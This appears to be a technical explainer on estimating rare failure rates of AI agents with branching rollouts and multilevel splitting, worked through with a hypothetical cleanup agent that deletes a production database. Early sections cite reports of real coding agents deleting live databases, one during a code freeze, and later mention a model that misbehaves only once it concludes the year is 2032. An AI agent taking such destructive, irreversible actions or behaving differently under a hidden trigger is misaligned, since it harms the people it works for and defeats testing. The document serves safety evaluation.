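# Branching Rollouts and Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Failures of AI Agents

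## The quantity being estimated and why plain sampling fails

Rare-event estimation uses statistics and computer simulation to estimate the probability of outcomes too rare to measure by counting them in ordinary samples. Physicists developed its main methods to study particles that cross thick radiation shields, and engineers adopted them to study failures of structures and machines. In the past few years, researchers have begun to apply them to language models, whose worst outputs may occur once in a hundred thousand responses or once in a billion.

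The problem is harder for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, because a single run can take many steps and change things outside the model. One approach is to save a run partway through, when it looks dangerous, and continue it many times from that point. These continuations are called branching rollouts. Multilevel splitting uses counts of these branches to estimate the probability that an ordinary run fails. Most published experiments measure single text responses, so their results may not apply to agents.

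### Rollouts and failure events

A tool-using agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, then samples its next action, such as a shell command or an edit to a file. A program outside the model carries out the action and returns the output, which is added to the text the model reads on the next turn. The environment is everything those actions can affect. Its state includes the files on disk, the contents of databases, the running processes and the credentials the agent can reach. A rollout is one complete run of the agent, from the start to an end state. It is more complex than a text response, which the model generates entirely, because much of an agent's transcript comes from its tools and the damage may be visible only in the environment.

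Suppose a coding agent is asked to clear duplicate resources out of a company's cloud account. The account holds the live production database, which customers depend on, and several disposable copies of it. On nearly every rollout, the agent deletes only the copies. Very rarely, it misreads a configuration file, lists the production database as a duplicate and deletes it. This failure is a real one, but the rate used here, one rollout in 100,000, is invented for the arithmetic.

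*An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website in much this way while using Anthropic's Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the production system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the production system, including years of course data. An earlier article, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025), describes a Replit agent that reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze. In April 2026, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane wrote that the coding agent Cursor had deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds (*AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company*, Good Morning America, 2026). These reports show that the failure happens, but they give no rate because they don't count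 the rollouts in which the same agents, with the same permissions, deleted nothing they shouldn't have.

To estimate a failure rate, an evaluator first needs a rule that classifies every finished rollout as failed or not failed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule as an indicator function $\Phi$, which equals 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it did not. The failure event is the set of all rollouts with $\Phi = 1$.

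The rule has to settle some awkward cases. Grigorev eventually recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. Does that rollout count? What about an agent that asks for permission and deletes the database after a hurried user approves? Claude Code has settings that control how often the agent checks with its user, and a different setting may well produce a different failure rate, so the settings belong to the description of the system under test. In the running example a rollout fails if the agent's commands remove the production database, whether or not anyone restores it later. (A grader that misapplies the rule, even on a tiny share of harmless rollouts, can swamp a rate of one in 100,000, and better sampling does nothing to fix that.)

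### Which randomness the estimate averages over

Two rollouts on the same task will usually differ, because the model samples each token from a probability distribution. Tools can add variation of their own, for instance when a server times out. Write $x$ for the task, including the starting state of the environment, and $\tau$ for a rollout. The failure probability on that one task is

$$\mu(x) = P(\Phi(\tau) = 1 \mid x).$$

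A deployed agent meets many tasks. Averaging over the distribution $D$ from which they come gives a different quantity:

$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\mu(x)].$$

Readers can't interpret an estimate until they know which of these quantities it is. Suppose that $\bar{p}$ is one in 100,000. The database agent might have that chance of deleting the database on every cleanup task. Or one task in 10,000 might have a misleading configuration file, and the agent might delete the database on 10% of its attempts at such a task and never on any other. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, a developer who found the misleading file could reproduce the failure in an afternoon, and a customer who had that file would face a risk 10,000 times the published figure.

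The two are hard to tell apart after the fact, as in Grigorev's accident. The root cause was a setup mistake, which belongs to $x$. The laptop may have been the rare part, and the agent may have been quite likely to erase the site given that laptop and configuration.

Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed and average over the model's sampling. In experiments with Gabe Wu, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center instead put all the randomness in the input. They drew random sequences of tokens and asked how often the model's top-ranked next token would be a particular word. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, Hilton (2025) remarked that the distinction makes little difference formally, since one can treat the model's random choices as extra random bits in the input. That is mathematically correct, but an evaluator still has to decide whether to run the next thousand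 rollouts on one task or on a thousand, and the answer depends on which average the evaluator wants.

Both studies worked with text. Yang and colleagues treat the output as a sequence of tokens that all come from the model, with no tool replies in between. Their experiments used GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model of about 2.6 billion parameters.

### The relative error of naive Monte Carlo

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to run the target model, meaning the model with its normal sampling settings, $N$ times and take the fraction of runs that fail. This is naive Monte Carlo. Let $p$ be the true probability, over whichever source of randomness the evaluator has chosen. Each independent rollout contributes a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. The average of $N$ such results has expected value $p$, which makes the estimate unbiased, and variance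 $p(1-p)/N$. The standard error is the square root of that variance. Dividing it by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

The product $Np$ is the expected number of failures. Accuracy therefore depends on the number of failures, and successful rollouts contribute almost nothing. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, which means 10 million rollouts when $p$ is 1 in 100,000. If each rollout lasted ten minutes, the test would take about 190 years of agent time. An evaluator could spread that time over many machines but would still have to pay for it.

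A rougher estimate needs fewer rollouts. With 400,000 rollouts, the expected number of failures is four and the relative error is 50%, which is enough to place the rate within an order of magnitude or so. But the number of rollouts needed still grows in proportion to $1/p$. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) gives the total computation as $c_0(1-p)/(\epsilon^2 p)$, where $c_0$ is the computation for one run and $\epsilon$ is the relative error wanted, and calls it prohibitive at probabilities such as $10^{-9}$.

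| True failure rate | Rollouts for one expected failure | Rollouts for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 100 billion |

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives the standard reason for dividing the error by $p$: an estimate of a tiny probability is useful only if its error is small compared with that probability. The absolute error of naive Monte Carlo shrinks as failures become rarer, so by that measure the method appears to improve just where it is useless. In the running example, an evaluator who ran nothing and reported zero would have an absolute error of only 0.00001 but a relative error of 100%.

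A modest test will usually estimate the rate as zero. With 10,000 rollouts of the database agent, the chance of seeing no deletion is about 90%. In the other 10% of cases, the evaluator reports a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher, at least ten times the true rate. No possible result is close to the true rate. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that the many zeros and few large overestimates would average out to the true rate if the whole test were repeated many times, which evaluators won't do in practice.

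### What a clean test establishes

A test without failures does put a ceiling on the rate. If the true probability is $p$, the chance that $N$ independent rollouts all pass is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If the database agent failed more than about once in 3,300 runs, 10,000 rollouts would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So 10,000 clean rollouts support the claim that its failure rate is below that level, which is still about 30 times higher than one in 100,000. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean rollouts. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 would complete all 300,000 without a failure only 5% of the time. Even an agent with a tenth of that failure rate would fail at least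 once about a quarter of the time.

The bound doesn't help compare two versions of an agent that both pass. Suppose a patch cuts the deletion rate from one in a million to one in ten million. A test of 100,000 rollouts would find no deletions about 90% of the time before the patch and 99% of the time after it, and in either case the upper bound from such a result would be 3 in 100,000.

It also assumes that rollouts are independent, an assumption evaluators can violate without noticing. In the earlier example, one task in 10,000 has a misleading configuration file, and the agent fails on 10% of its attempts there. Suppose an evaluator picks 1,000 tasks at random and runs each 10,000 times, for a total of 10 million rollouts. There is about a 90% chance that none of the chosen tasks has the bad file, in which case every rollout passes. Putting $N$ = 10 million into the formula then gives a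 ceiling of 3 in 10 million, about thirty times below the true average failure rate. Repeating rollouts on a task improves the estimate for that task, but the number of distinct tasks limits what the evaluator can claim about the average over tasks.

### Why such small rates matter

An agent that deletes a database in one of every 100,000 rollouts will delete ten a day on average at a million rollouts a day, even though that rate sounds tolerable for a single user. The chance of at least one failure in $M$ independent rollouts is $1-(1-p)^M$, which for small $p$ reaches about 63% when $M = 1/p$ and 95% when $M = 3/p$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes low-probability events under large-scale use as "eventual certainties" and treats naive sampling as computationally infeasible for rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling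 for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the premise that rare, severe failures can matter in practice at deployment scale. Yang and colleagues consider a world where more than a billion users run agents continuously, so that even a one-in-a-billion failure would recur.

Hilton cares about small probabilities for a different reason. A failure that is extremely rare on the inputs used in testing can become much more common when the inputs change, so a tiny probability in testing may be the only sign of a large one elsewhere. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. On this view, the measured probability is a poor forecast of the failure rate in deployment, but it is useful for building test distributions that might trigger the bad behavior and then choosing models with low estimated failure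 probabilities on them. The argument from volume requires an estimate of the failure rate on realistic tasks, accurate to perhaps a factor of a few, while Hilton's mostly requires a method that can detect a failure that sampling would miss.

Someone who has to argue that an agent is safe enough to release needs to know how often it fails. Red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can show that the database agent is capable of the deletion but, as Yang and colleagues point out, not how often the deletion occurs. They want the rate so they can judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable and where human oversight should go. If a deletion costs a company $200,000 on average and happens once in 100,000 rollouts, the expected loss is $2 per rollout, and paying a person to approve each delete command may be worthwhile. If it happens once in 10 million rollouts,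 the expected loss is two cents, and paying for approval probably isn't worthwhile. A test of 10,000 rollouts with no deletions is compatible with either rate.

### Three families of methods

The solution is to make failures common in the simulation while keeping track of how much more common they have become. Herman Kahn worked on a version of this problem at the RAND Corporation in the late 1940s. In *Particle histories for plane slabs*, Kahn (1948) applied sampling techniques to the transmission of radiation through shields, looking for a compromise between many easily calculated particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones. In *Monte Carlo*, Kahn and Mann (1957) included both importance sampling and "Russian roulette and splitting" in their list of techniques for reducing variance. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, still called splitting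 and importance sampling the two primary techniques for rare events.

Multilevel splitting copies the runs that get part of the way to failure and continues each copy independently, so that the small failure probability becomes a product of larger ones. In a shielding calculation, for example, it copies the particles that have already penetrated deep into the wall. Importance sampling draws runs from an altered model that fails often, then weights each run to correct for the alteration. Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 for engineering reliability problems, also uses intermediate levels, but it generates new samples at each level by making small random changes to the inputs of the samples already there.

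## How multilevel splitting works and what it assumes

Multilevel splitting rests on an identity from elementary probability. Suppose that a rollout cannot fail without first passing through intermediate events $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, nested so that every rollout in $A_2$ is also in $A_1$, and so on up to the failure event, $A_m$. Then

$$p = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_m \mid A_{m-1}) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m.$$

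The product can be tiny even though none of its factors is. For example, six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million, and a few hundred runs are enough to measure a probability of 0.1 reasonably well.

An evaluator usually defines the events with a progress score, a number that a program computes from an unfinished rollout to indicate roughly how close it is to failure. Each level is a threshold on that score, and $A_k$ happens when a rollout crosses the $k$th threshold. Finding a good score for an agent is a separate, hard problem, so we assume for now that one is available.

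In the database example, the agent might list the production database as a duplicate in 1 rollout in 100. In 1 in 20 of those, it might write a deletion script that covers the database, and in 1 in 50 of those, it might run the script without catching the mistake. These rates are also invented, and they multiply to the overall 1 in 100,000. If the evaluator could start runs from points where the agent had already written the bad script, measuring the last rate would take only about a thousand runs. Splitting provides these starting points by copying the rollouts that reach them.

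### The algorithm

1. Start $N$ rollouts of the target model and give each a weight of $1/N$. Run each one until it reaches the first level or ends.
2. When a rollout reaches the level, save a snapshot, meaning a copy of everything needed to restart it from that moment. The saved states are the level's entry states.
3. Fork each snapshot into $R_1$ continuations and divide its weight equally among them.
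4. Run every continuation, with fresh random choices, until it reaches the next level or ends. Save, fork and divide again at each level.
5. Add up the weights of all the runs that end in failure. The sum is the estimate of $p$.

The division of weight dates back to the method's origin. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes a 1951 description by Kahn and Harris in which a particle that enters a more important region splits in two, and each half carries half the weight.

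A tree small enough to work by hand starts with four rollouts, A to D, and makes four copies at each of two levels:

| Stage | Runs started | Weight of each | Runs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 4 (A, B, C, D) | 1/4 | 1 (B) |
| From level 1 | 4 copies of B | 1/16 | 2 (B2 and B3) |
| From level 2 | 4 copies each of B2 and B3 | 1/64 | 3 failures, all copies of B2 |

Three failures, each with a weight of 1/64, give an estimate of 3/64, or about 4.7%. Multiplying the fractions that got through each stage, 1/4 × 2/4 × 3/8, gives the same answer. The last fraction, 3/8, is a conditional failure rate, the share of continuations from level 2 that fail. It is eight times the estimate, and reporting it as the agent's failure rate is probably the easiest mistake to make with branching rollouts.

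### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the target model, continued from a saved state $s$, ends in failure. A run of weight $w$ standing at $s$ will add $wV(s)$ to the final sum on average. If the evaluator replaces it with $R$ copies of weight $w/R$, their average contribution is

$$R \times \frac{w}{R} \times V(s) = wV(s).$$

Forking therefore leaves the expected total unchanged, at any state and with any number of copies. Before any forking, each of the $N$ rollouts contributes $p/N$ on average, so the final sum averages $p$. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2016) proves the same result by induction over the levels.

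The estimate is right on average even if the levels are unrelated to failure, though such levels would make it useless in practice. It also stays right on average when a failure skips some levels, as long as the evaluator counts that failure at the weight the run carried when it failed.

The argument holds only if the decision to fork depends on what happened before the snapshot, and not on what the original run did afterwards. Evaluators will be tempted to break this rule, because the natural way to find a dangerous moment is to take a transcript that ended badly and back up a few steps. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from reconstructed steps of failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each step. This suits their purpose of finding where a run went wrong, but the results cannot be combined into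 an overall failure rate because the states came from runs already known to have failed.

### How many copies to make

Glasserman and colleagues studied fixed splitting, in which the evaluator sets the levels and the number of copies in advance. If a run at one level has probability $p$ of reaching the next, their rule is to make about $1/p$ copies of it, so that on average one copy gets through. With more copies, the number of runs grows geometrically from level to level, and with fewer, the runs die out before they reach the failure. If $1/p$ is not a whole number, the evaluator can choose at random between the two nearest whole numbers and divide by the mean number of copies, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

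In one of their tests, on a queueing network with a true probability of $5.68 \times 10^{-13}$, the rule gave 4.1 copies. With about 500 seconds of computing time, four copies gave a relative error of 5%. Two copies gave an estimate of zero, and seven gave a relative error of 131%. An evaluator won't know the right number of copies for a new agent, but can estimate it roughly with a pilot test.

For the database agent, the rule gives 20 copies at the first level and 50 at the second. Of 1,000 starting rollouts, about 10 would list the production database as a duplicate. Copying each of those 20 times gives 200 runs, about 10 of which would produce a bad script. Copying each of those 50 times gives 500 runs, about 10 of which would end in a deletion. Each deletion has a weight of one millionth, so the estimate is 1 in 100,000. The test takes 1,700 runs, 700 of them partial. On average, 1,700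 ordinary rollouts would produce 0.017 deletions.

The proof that fixed splitting is efficient, not just unbiased, also requires that a run can enter each level through only a limited number of states. Glasserman and colleagues call this the most significant of their restrictions. A single queue satisfies it, but an agent does not, because its transcript is almost never the same twice.

### The idealized variance

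Suppose an evaluator could draw $N$ independent samples at every level, each from the exact distribution of states in which ordinary rollouts enter that level. The fraction that gets through level $k$ then has a squared relative error of $(1-p_k)/(Np_k)$, which is the naive Monte Carlo formula applied to one step. For independent factors these errors add, as long as they are small:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}.$$

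With six levels, each with probability 0.1, each term is $9/N$ and the total is $54/N$. Naive Monte Carlo with $N$ rollouts has a squared relative error of about $1{,}000{,}000/N$. To reach a relative error of 10%, splitting would need 5,400 samples per level, and naive Monte Carlo would need 100 million rollouts.

This comparison overstates splitting's advantage in several ways. It counts only $N$ samples, but the six levels use $6N$, or 32,400, which is still about 3,000 times fewer than 100 million. It also assumes that the evaluator spaced the levels evenly. Bréhier (2015) notes in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* that equal conditional probabilities minimize the variance for a given number of levels, and unequal ones can increase it substantially. If three of the six levels merged into one jump of probability 0.001, the total would rise from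 $54/N$ to $1{,}026/N$.

At a fixed $N$, adding more evenly spaced levels lowers the total toward $-\ln(p)/N$, which is $13.8/N$ for a one-in-a-million event. But each extra level requires another $N$ samples.

The most optimistic assumption is that the samples at each level are independent, because in practice they are copies of a few runs from the previous level.

### Copies share ancestors

In the small tree, all three failures descend from B2, which descends from B. If B had ended one step earlier, the estimate would have been zero. The eight final runs provide less evidence than eight independent runs would, because they depend on what happened to one rollout.

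Shared ancestry does little harm if every entry state at a level has the same chance of ending in failure, because then it doesn't matter which ones the evaluator happened to copy. Lagnoux and Lezaud make this precise by splitting the variance in two. Let $s_k$ be the expected number of runs that set out for level $k$, and $n_k$ the expected number of entry states saved there. Let $c_k$ be the standard deviation of the failure probability across those entry states, divided by its mean. In this notation, their formula for fixed splitting is

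$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1-p_k}{s_k p_k} + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \left(1-\frac{1}{R_k}\right)\frac{c_k^2}{n_k}.$$

The left-hand sum is the idealized variance again. The right-hand sum arises because some entry states are more dangerous than others. Starting more runs from the same states cannot shrink it, because it depends on how many separate states there are.

For the 1,700-run test of the database agent, the left-hand sum is 0.29, which gives a relative error of 54%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 340,000 rollouts to match that. Now suppose that nine in ten of the agents that list the production database as a duplicate also plan to check with the user and never write the bad script, so only one entry state in ten is dangerous. The right-hand sum then adds 0.86, and the relative error rises to 107%. In about 37% of such tests, no rollout reaches a dangerous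 entry state and the estimate is zero. Making 1,000 copies of each saved state instead of 20 would not change that 37%. The evaluator would have to start more rollouts or find a level that separates the agents that plan to check from those that don't.

Multilevel splitting can be unbiased and still nearly always give an estimate that is too low, a problem the literature calls "apparent bias". In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) simulated a particle that can cross between two low-energy regions through an upper or a lower channel, and used its horizontal position as the score. They repeated the procedure two million times, with 100 runs in each repetition. In 98% of the repetitions that gave a nonzero estimate, every successful run had used the lower channel, and the average estimate was $5.5 \times 10^{-10}$.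 In fewer than one in 1,000, every successful run had used the upper channel, and the average estimate was $2.3 \times 10^{-6}$. These rare repetitions supplied about three-quarters of the overall average. An evaluator who ran the procedure once would almost certainly have reported about a quarter of that average, with no sign that anything was wrong. In a smaller example with 20 runs, all 20 final runs descended from two ancestors.

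Glasserman and colleagues had the same problem with two queues in a row, where the rare event was a very long second queue. They set their levels by the length of the second queue, which worked well when that queue was the bottleneck. When the first queue was the bottleneck, the event usually happened because the first queue built up and then drained into the second, and the levels did not reflect that buildup. For an event with a true probability of $3.16 \times 10^{-30}$, the estimate was 40 times too low.

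So an evaluator can't compute error bars by counting failures as though they were independent. The simplest remedy is to repeat the whole procedure many times from new starting rollouts and measure the spread of the estimates. With few repetitions, that spread can be far too small, as the two-channel example shows. Another method takes less computation because it estimates the variance from the family tree of a single test. Du and Guyader (2019), in *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove that this method works for a related class of algorithms. They expect it to work for adaptive splitting too, but adaptive splitting doesn't satisfy the assumptions of their proof.

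### Adaptive levels

An evaluator who has never tested an agent before will probably space the levels badly. Adaptive multilevel splitting takes the levels from the runs themselves. In the version that Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, analyze, the evaluator runs $N$ rollouts to the end and records the highest score that each one reached. The rollout with the lowest maximum is the one to discard. To replace it, the evaluator picks one of the others at random, goes back to the first moment at which that rollout passed the discarded maximum, and continues a new copy from there. This repeats until every run in the set has reached the failure level. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by $1 - 1/N$, so after $J$ replacements it is

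$$\hat p = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{J}.$$

With $N = 100$ rollouts, an estimate of $p = 1/100{,}000$ corresponds to about $J = 1{,}146$ replacements. In general, $J$ is close to $-N\ln p$, so the work grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$.

Cérou and colleagues prove that for large $N$ the squared relative error lies between two limits:

$$\frac{-\ln p}{N} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} \;\le\; \frac{2(1-p)}{Np}.$$

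The lower limit applies when the score is ideal, meaning that it equals the probability of failure from the current state. An evaluator who had that score would already know $p$, because $p$ is the score's value at the start. The upper limit is twice the figure for naive Monte Carlo with $N$ rollouts. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the range runs from $11.5/N$ to about $200{,}000/N$, so a bad enough score makes splitting worse than naive Monte Carlo. The proof covers processes that move continuously, such as diffusing particles. Agents move in discrete steps, so these limits are only a guide for them.

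The choice of where to copy follows the rule against looking ahead, even though the evaluator has seen how every run turned out. The new copy starts at the first moment the chosen run passed the discarded maximum, and it uses nothing that happened later. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues prove that with the right bookkeeping the adaptive estimate is exactly unbiased for processes that move in discrete steps, whatever the score and number of runs.

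The bookkeeping matters most when several runs tie for the lowest maximum. The evaluator must then discard all of them together and reduce the estimate by the fraction discarded. In a test with a true probability of $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$, a version that always replaced exactly one run gave an average of $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$, about 85 times too low. Another version that also restarted copies from states equal to the current level gave about half the true value. Ties were fairly unusual in that simulation, where a particle's position could take any value, but they would be routine for an agent whose score counts a handful of milestones. If every run ties below the failure level, the procedure stops and returns zero.

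The proof that the estimate is exactly unbiased applies to copies that continue by running the process forward. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* instead combines adaptive levels with the random changes of subset simulation, accepting only changes that keep a sample above the level. For adaptive methods of this type, Cérou and Guyader (2014) prove in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that the estimate converges to the true probability as the number of samples grows, with the same limiting variance as with the best-placed fixed levels. This guarantee is weaker because it allows some bias at any finite sample size.

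Adaptive splitting also requires more snapshots. The evaluator cannot know beforehand where a copy will have to start, and so must save a snapshot whenever a run exceeds its previous highest score, rather than only when it crosses a fixed level. Alternatively, the evaluator can use a pilot test to set the levels, discard the pilot runs, and then use fixed splitting with new rollouts. Because the levels are set before the new rollouts begin, the simple unbiasedness argument applies in full.

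### What the method assumes of an agent

The proofs above concern queues, particles and abstract random processes. Carrying them over to an agent takes four assumptions.

The saved state has to determine the probabilities of everything that can happen next. For a single text response, that state is just the prompt, the tokens so far, and the sampling settings. For a tool-using agent, it also includes the whole environment and any data that outside services have stored. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies fixed-level splitting to communication networks, stores the complete state of the simulator whenever a run reaches a level. This is feasible because the whole network exists inside one program, unlike a cloud account. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during agent training, addresses the problem that a snapshot taken during an action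 can mix effects from different points in the run. A copy made from such a snapshot starts in a state no ordinary rollout would reach, and no weighting can correct for that. It is safer to save after a tool has finished, while the environment waits for the model's next response.

Copies also have to continue independently. Each needs its own random choices, because 20 copies that make identical choices give no more information than one. Each also needs its own environment. If all 20 copies of the database agent worked in the same cloud account, the first deletion would leave the other 19 with nothing to delete. Rate limits and shared caches can cause subtler interference. Interference between copies biases the estimate because it changes what they do, whereas identical random choices only waste effort.

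Every continuation must use the same model weights, instructions, tools and sampling temperature as an ordinary rollout. If an evaluator raises the temperature after the first level to get more variety among the copies, the estimate is for a different agent. The same is true if a restored agent can see from the system clock that three days have passed since its last command. The statistical weights in splitting correct only for the copying. Unlike those in importance sampling, they do not correct for changes to the model.

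Finally, failures have to pass through the levels in steps that are not themselves rare. Suppose the database agent has a second way to fail. Once in 100,000 rollouts, without warning, it types a wildcard into a routine command and deletes everything. The true failure rate is now 2 in 100,000. In about 99% of tests with 1,000 starting rollouts, this second failure never appears, and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000. In the other 1%, it appears in a starting rollout, which has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is at least 50 times too high.

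## Progress scores that mark the way to failure

Multilevel splitting gives the right answer on average with any progress score, but a poor score can make a single test nearly worthless. An evaluator needs a score that rises as an unfinished run becomes more likely to fail.

### The ideal score

The ideal score is $V(s)$ from the last section, the probability that a run continued from state $s$ ends in failure. Mathematicians who study splitting call it the committor. For the database agent, the invented rates imply that $V$ is 1 in 100,000 at the start, 1 in 1,000 once the agent has listed the production database as a duplicate, and 1 in 50 once it has written the bad script. If the levels are thresholds on $V$ and $V$ rises in small steps during a run, all the runs that enter a level are about equally likely to fail, and the extra variance from shared ancestors nearly disappears.

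Unfortunately, nobody can compute this score. Its value at the start is the overall failure rate itself, as Yang and colleagues point out, and later values are hardly easier. For a text response, $V$ is an average over every possible next token $u$:

$$V(s) = \sum_u P(u \mid s)\, V(su),$$

where $su$ is the text so far with $u$ added. Each $V(su)$ is another average of the same kind. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ different outputs of only ten tokens. An agent's transcript is usually much longer and includes replies from tools, whose probabilities the evaluator may not know at all.

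Yang and colleagues argue that training a model to predict $V$ from past rollouts is also a rare-event problem, because the training data would contain only about one failure in every $1/p$ rollouts. A million rollouts of the database agent would contain about ten failures. The failure rule $\Phi$ can't be used instead, because it gives a zero to every run that hasn't failed, including those that came very close.

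A score doesn't have to be accurate as a probability, though, because any score that puts states in the same order as $V$ can produce the same levels. Liu and colleagues group unfinished responses instead of ranking them, and for that it is enough that responses in the same group have similar values of $V$.

### Scores an evaluator can build

The simplest score counts milestones, which a program checks for after every tool call. For the database agent, it might add one point when the production database's identifier appears in the list of duplicates and another when it appears in a script next to a delete command. This score is easy to compute and inspect. But it covers only the routes to failure that the evaluator thought of, and it has only a few whole-number values, which leaves large gaps between levels.

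A judge model is a second language model that reads the transcript so far and rates, say from 0 to 100, how likely the run is to end with the production database deleted. It can cover more than a list can. For example, it might raise its rating when the agent has logged in to the wrong account, even if nobody listed that as a warning sign. Each rating requires a model call, and ratings of the same transcript may vary, which adds variance but no bias. The judge's input must include only what happened before the snapshot. Liu and colleagues used a version of this approach in one of their experiments, where a grader built for finished answers scored unfinished ones.

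A classifier can also work from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. An evaluator could record activations early in many rollouts, label each rollout by whether the agent went on to write the bad script, and train a small classifier to predict the label. Using the script rather than the deletion as the label eases the shortage of examples, because a million rollouts would contain about 500 bad scripts. Earlier studies cited by Liu and colleagues found that activations early in a response can help predict whether the finished response will be safe. However, this classifier would predict bad scripts and might miss any failure that doesn't involve one.

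Clustering activations requires no labels. The evaluator collects activations from thousands of unfinished runs and groups similar ones together, in the hope that runs with similar internal states have similar chances of failure. Clusters have no natural order, so they can't serve as levels in ordinary splitting, but they suit a method that spreads runs across all the clusters.

Both kinds of activation score require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. Liu and colleagues suggest clustering the output of a separate text-embedding model instead, but leave this to future work. With agents, another problem is that activations reflect only what the model has read. A misleading configuration file on the disk doesn't affect them until the agent opens it.

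### How a score can miss a failure

Many available scores measure harm that is already visible, but the evaluator needs to predict harm to come. Liu and colleagues give an example using a small model that writes children's stories, which fail if a toxicity classifier scores them at 7 or more. One story began with a "stubborn donkey" and scored −1.19 after four tokens and −4.13 after eight, so it seemed to be getting safer. After twelve tokens it scored 0.68, still lower than a story about a mouse at 1.36. The donkey story then jumped to 6.33 and went on to fail, while the mouse story ended at 1.53. The failing versions had the donkey put its head out of a hole "and kick it" or "in the wall", so a failure here is a high classifier score and not necessarily toxic text. For the database agent, a score that counted deleted production resources would have the same defect to a greater degree, because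 it would stay at zero until the damage was done.

A run can also look dangerous and then recover. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, studied random processes that fail if some quantity is above a threshold at a fixed end time. With the obvious score, the quantity itself, every run in the test may cross the threshold early and fall back before the end, making the estimate zero even though the true probability is not. They designed a score that also depends on time, so that a run reaches the top level only if it ends in failure. An agent can likewise write a bad script and then notice the mistake, so its score should be able to fall, and the top level should be the deletion itself.

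It is more serious when the score misses an entire route to failure. Suppose the database agent has a second, gradual route. In 1 rollout in 500, it switches its session to the production account, and in 1 in 100 of those rollouts, it then runs a routine cleanup command there without noticing the switch. This route adds 2 failures per 100,000 rollouts, which brings the true rate to 3 in 100,000. But the milestone score never rises along this route, because no list or script names the production database.

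With 1,000 starting rollouts, the second kind of failure appears in only about 2% of tests. The other 98% give estimates that average 1 in 100,000, a third of the true rate. When the failure does appear, it carries the full starting weight of 1/1,000 and pushes the estimate to at least 33 times the true rate. Per 100,000 rollouts, the overall average is

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 101 = 3,$$

so the estimator has the apparent bias described in the last section: it is right on average and far too low in almost every test. Repetition may not reveal the problem. If the evaluator runs the whole test ten times, there is about an 82% chance that all ten miss the second route, and their average then has a standard error of only about 17% around the wrong answer.

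A better score would fix this case. If the evaluator also forked each run 100 times at the switch of account, the second route would appear in about 72% of tests instead of 2%, though this would require about 200 more partial runs. The difficulty is knowing that the account matters. Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest repeating the tests with a different score and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap, since the expected value is the same for every valid score. This check is worth doing but isn't conclusive, because a score that followed only the account would usually give about 2 in 100,000, and after ten tests with each score the two intervals would probably overlap. The transcripts of the failures would be more informative, because they would show two different accidents whose rates ought to be added.

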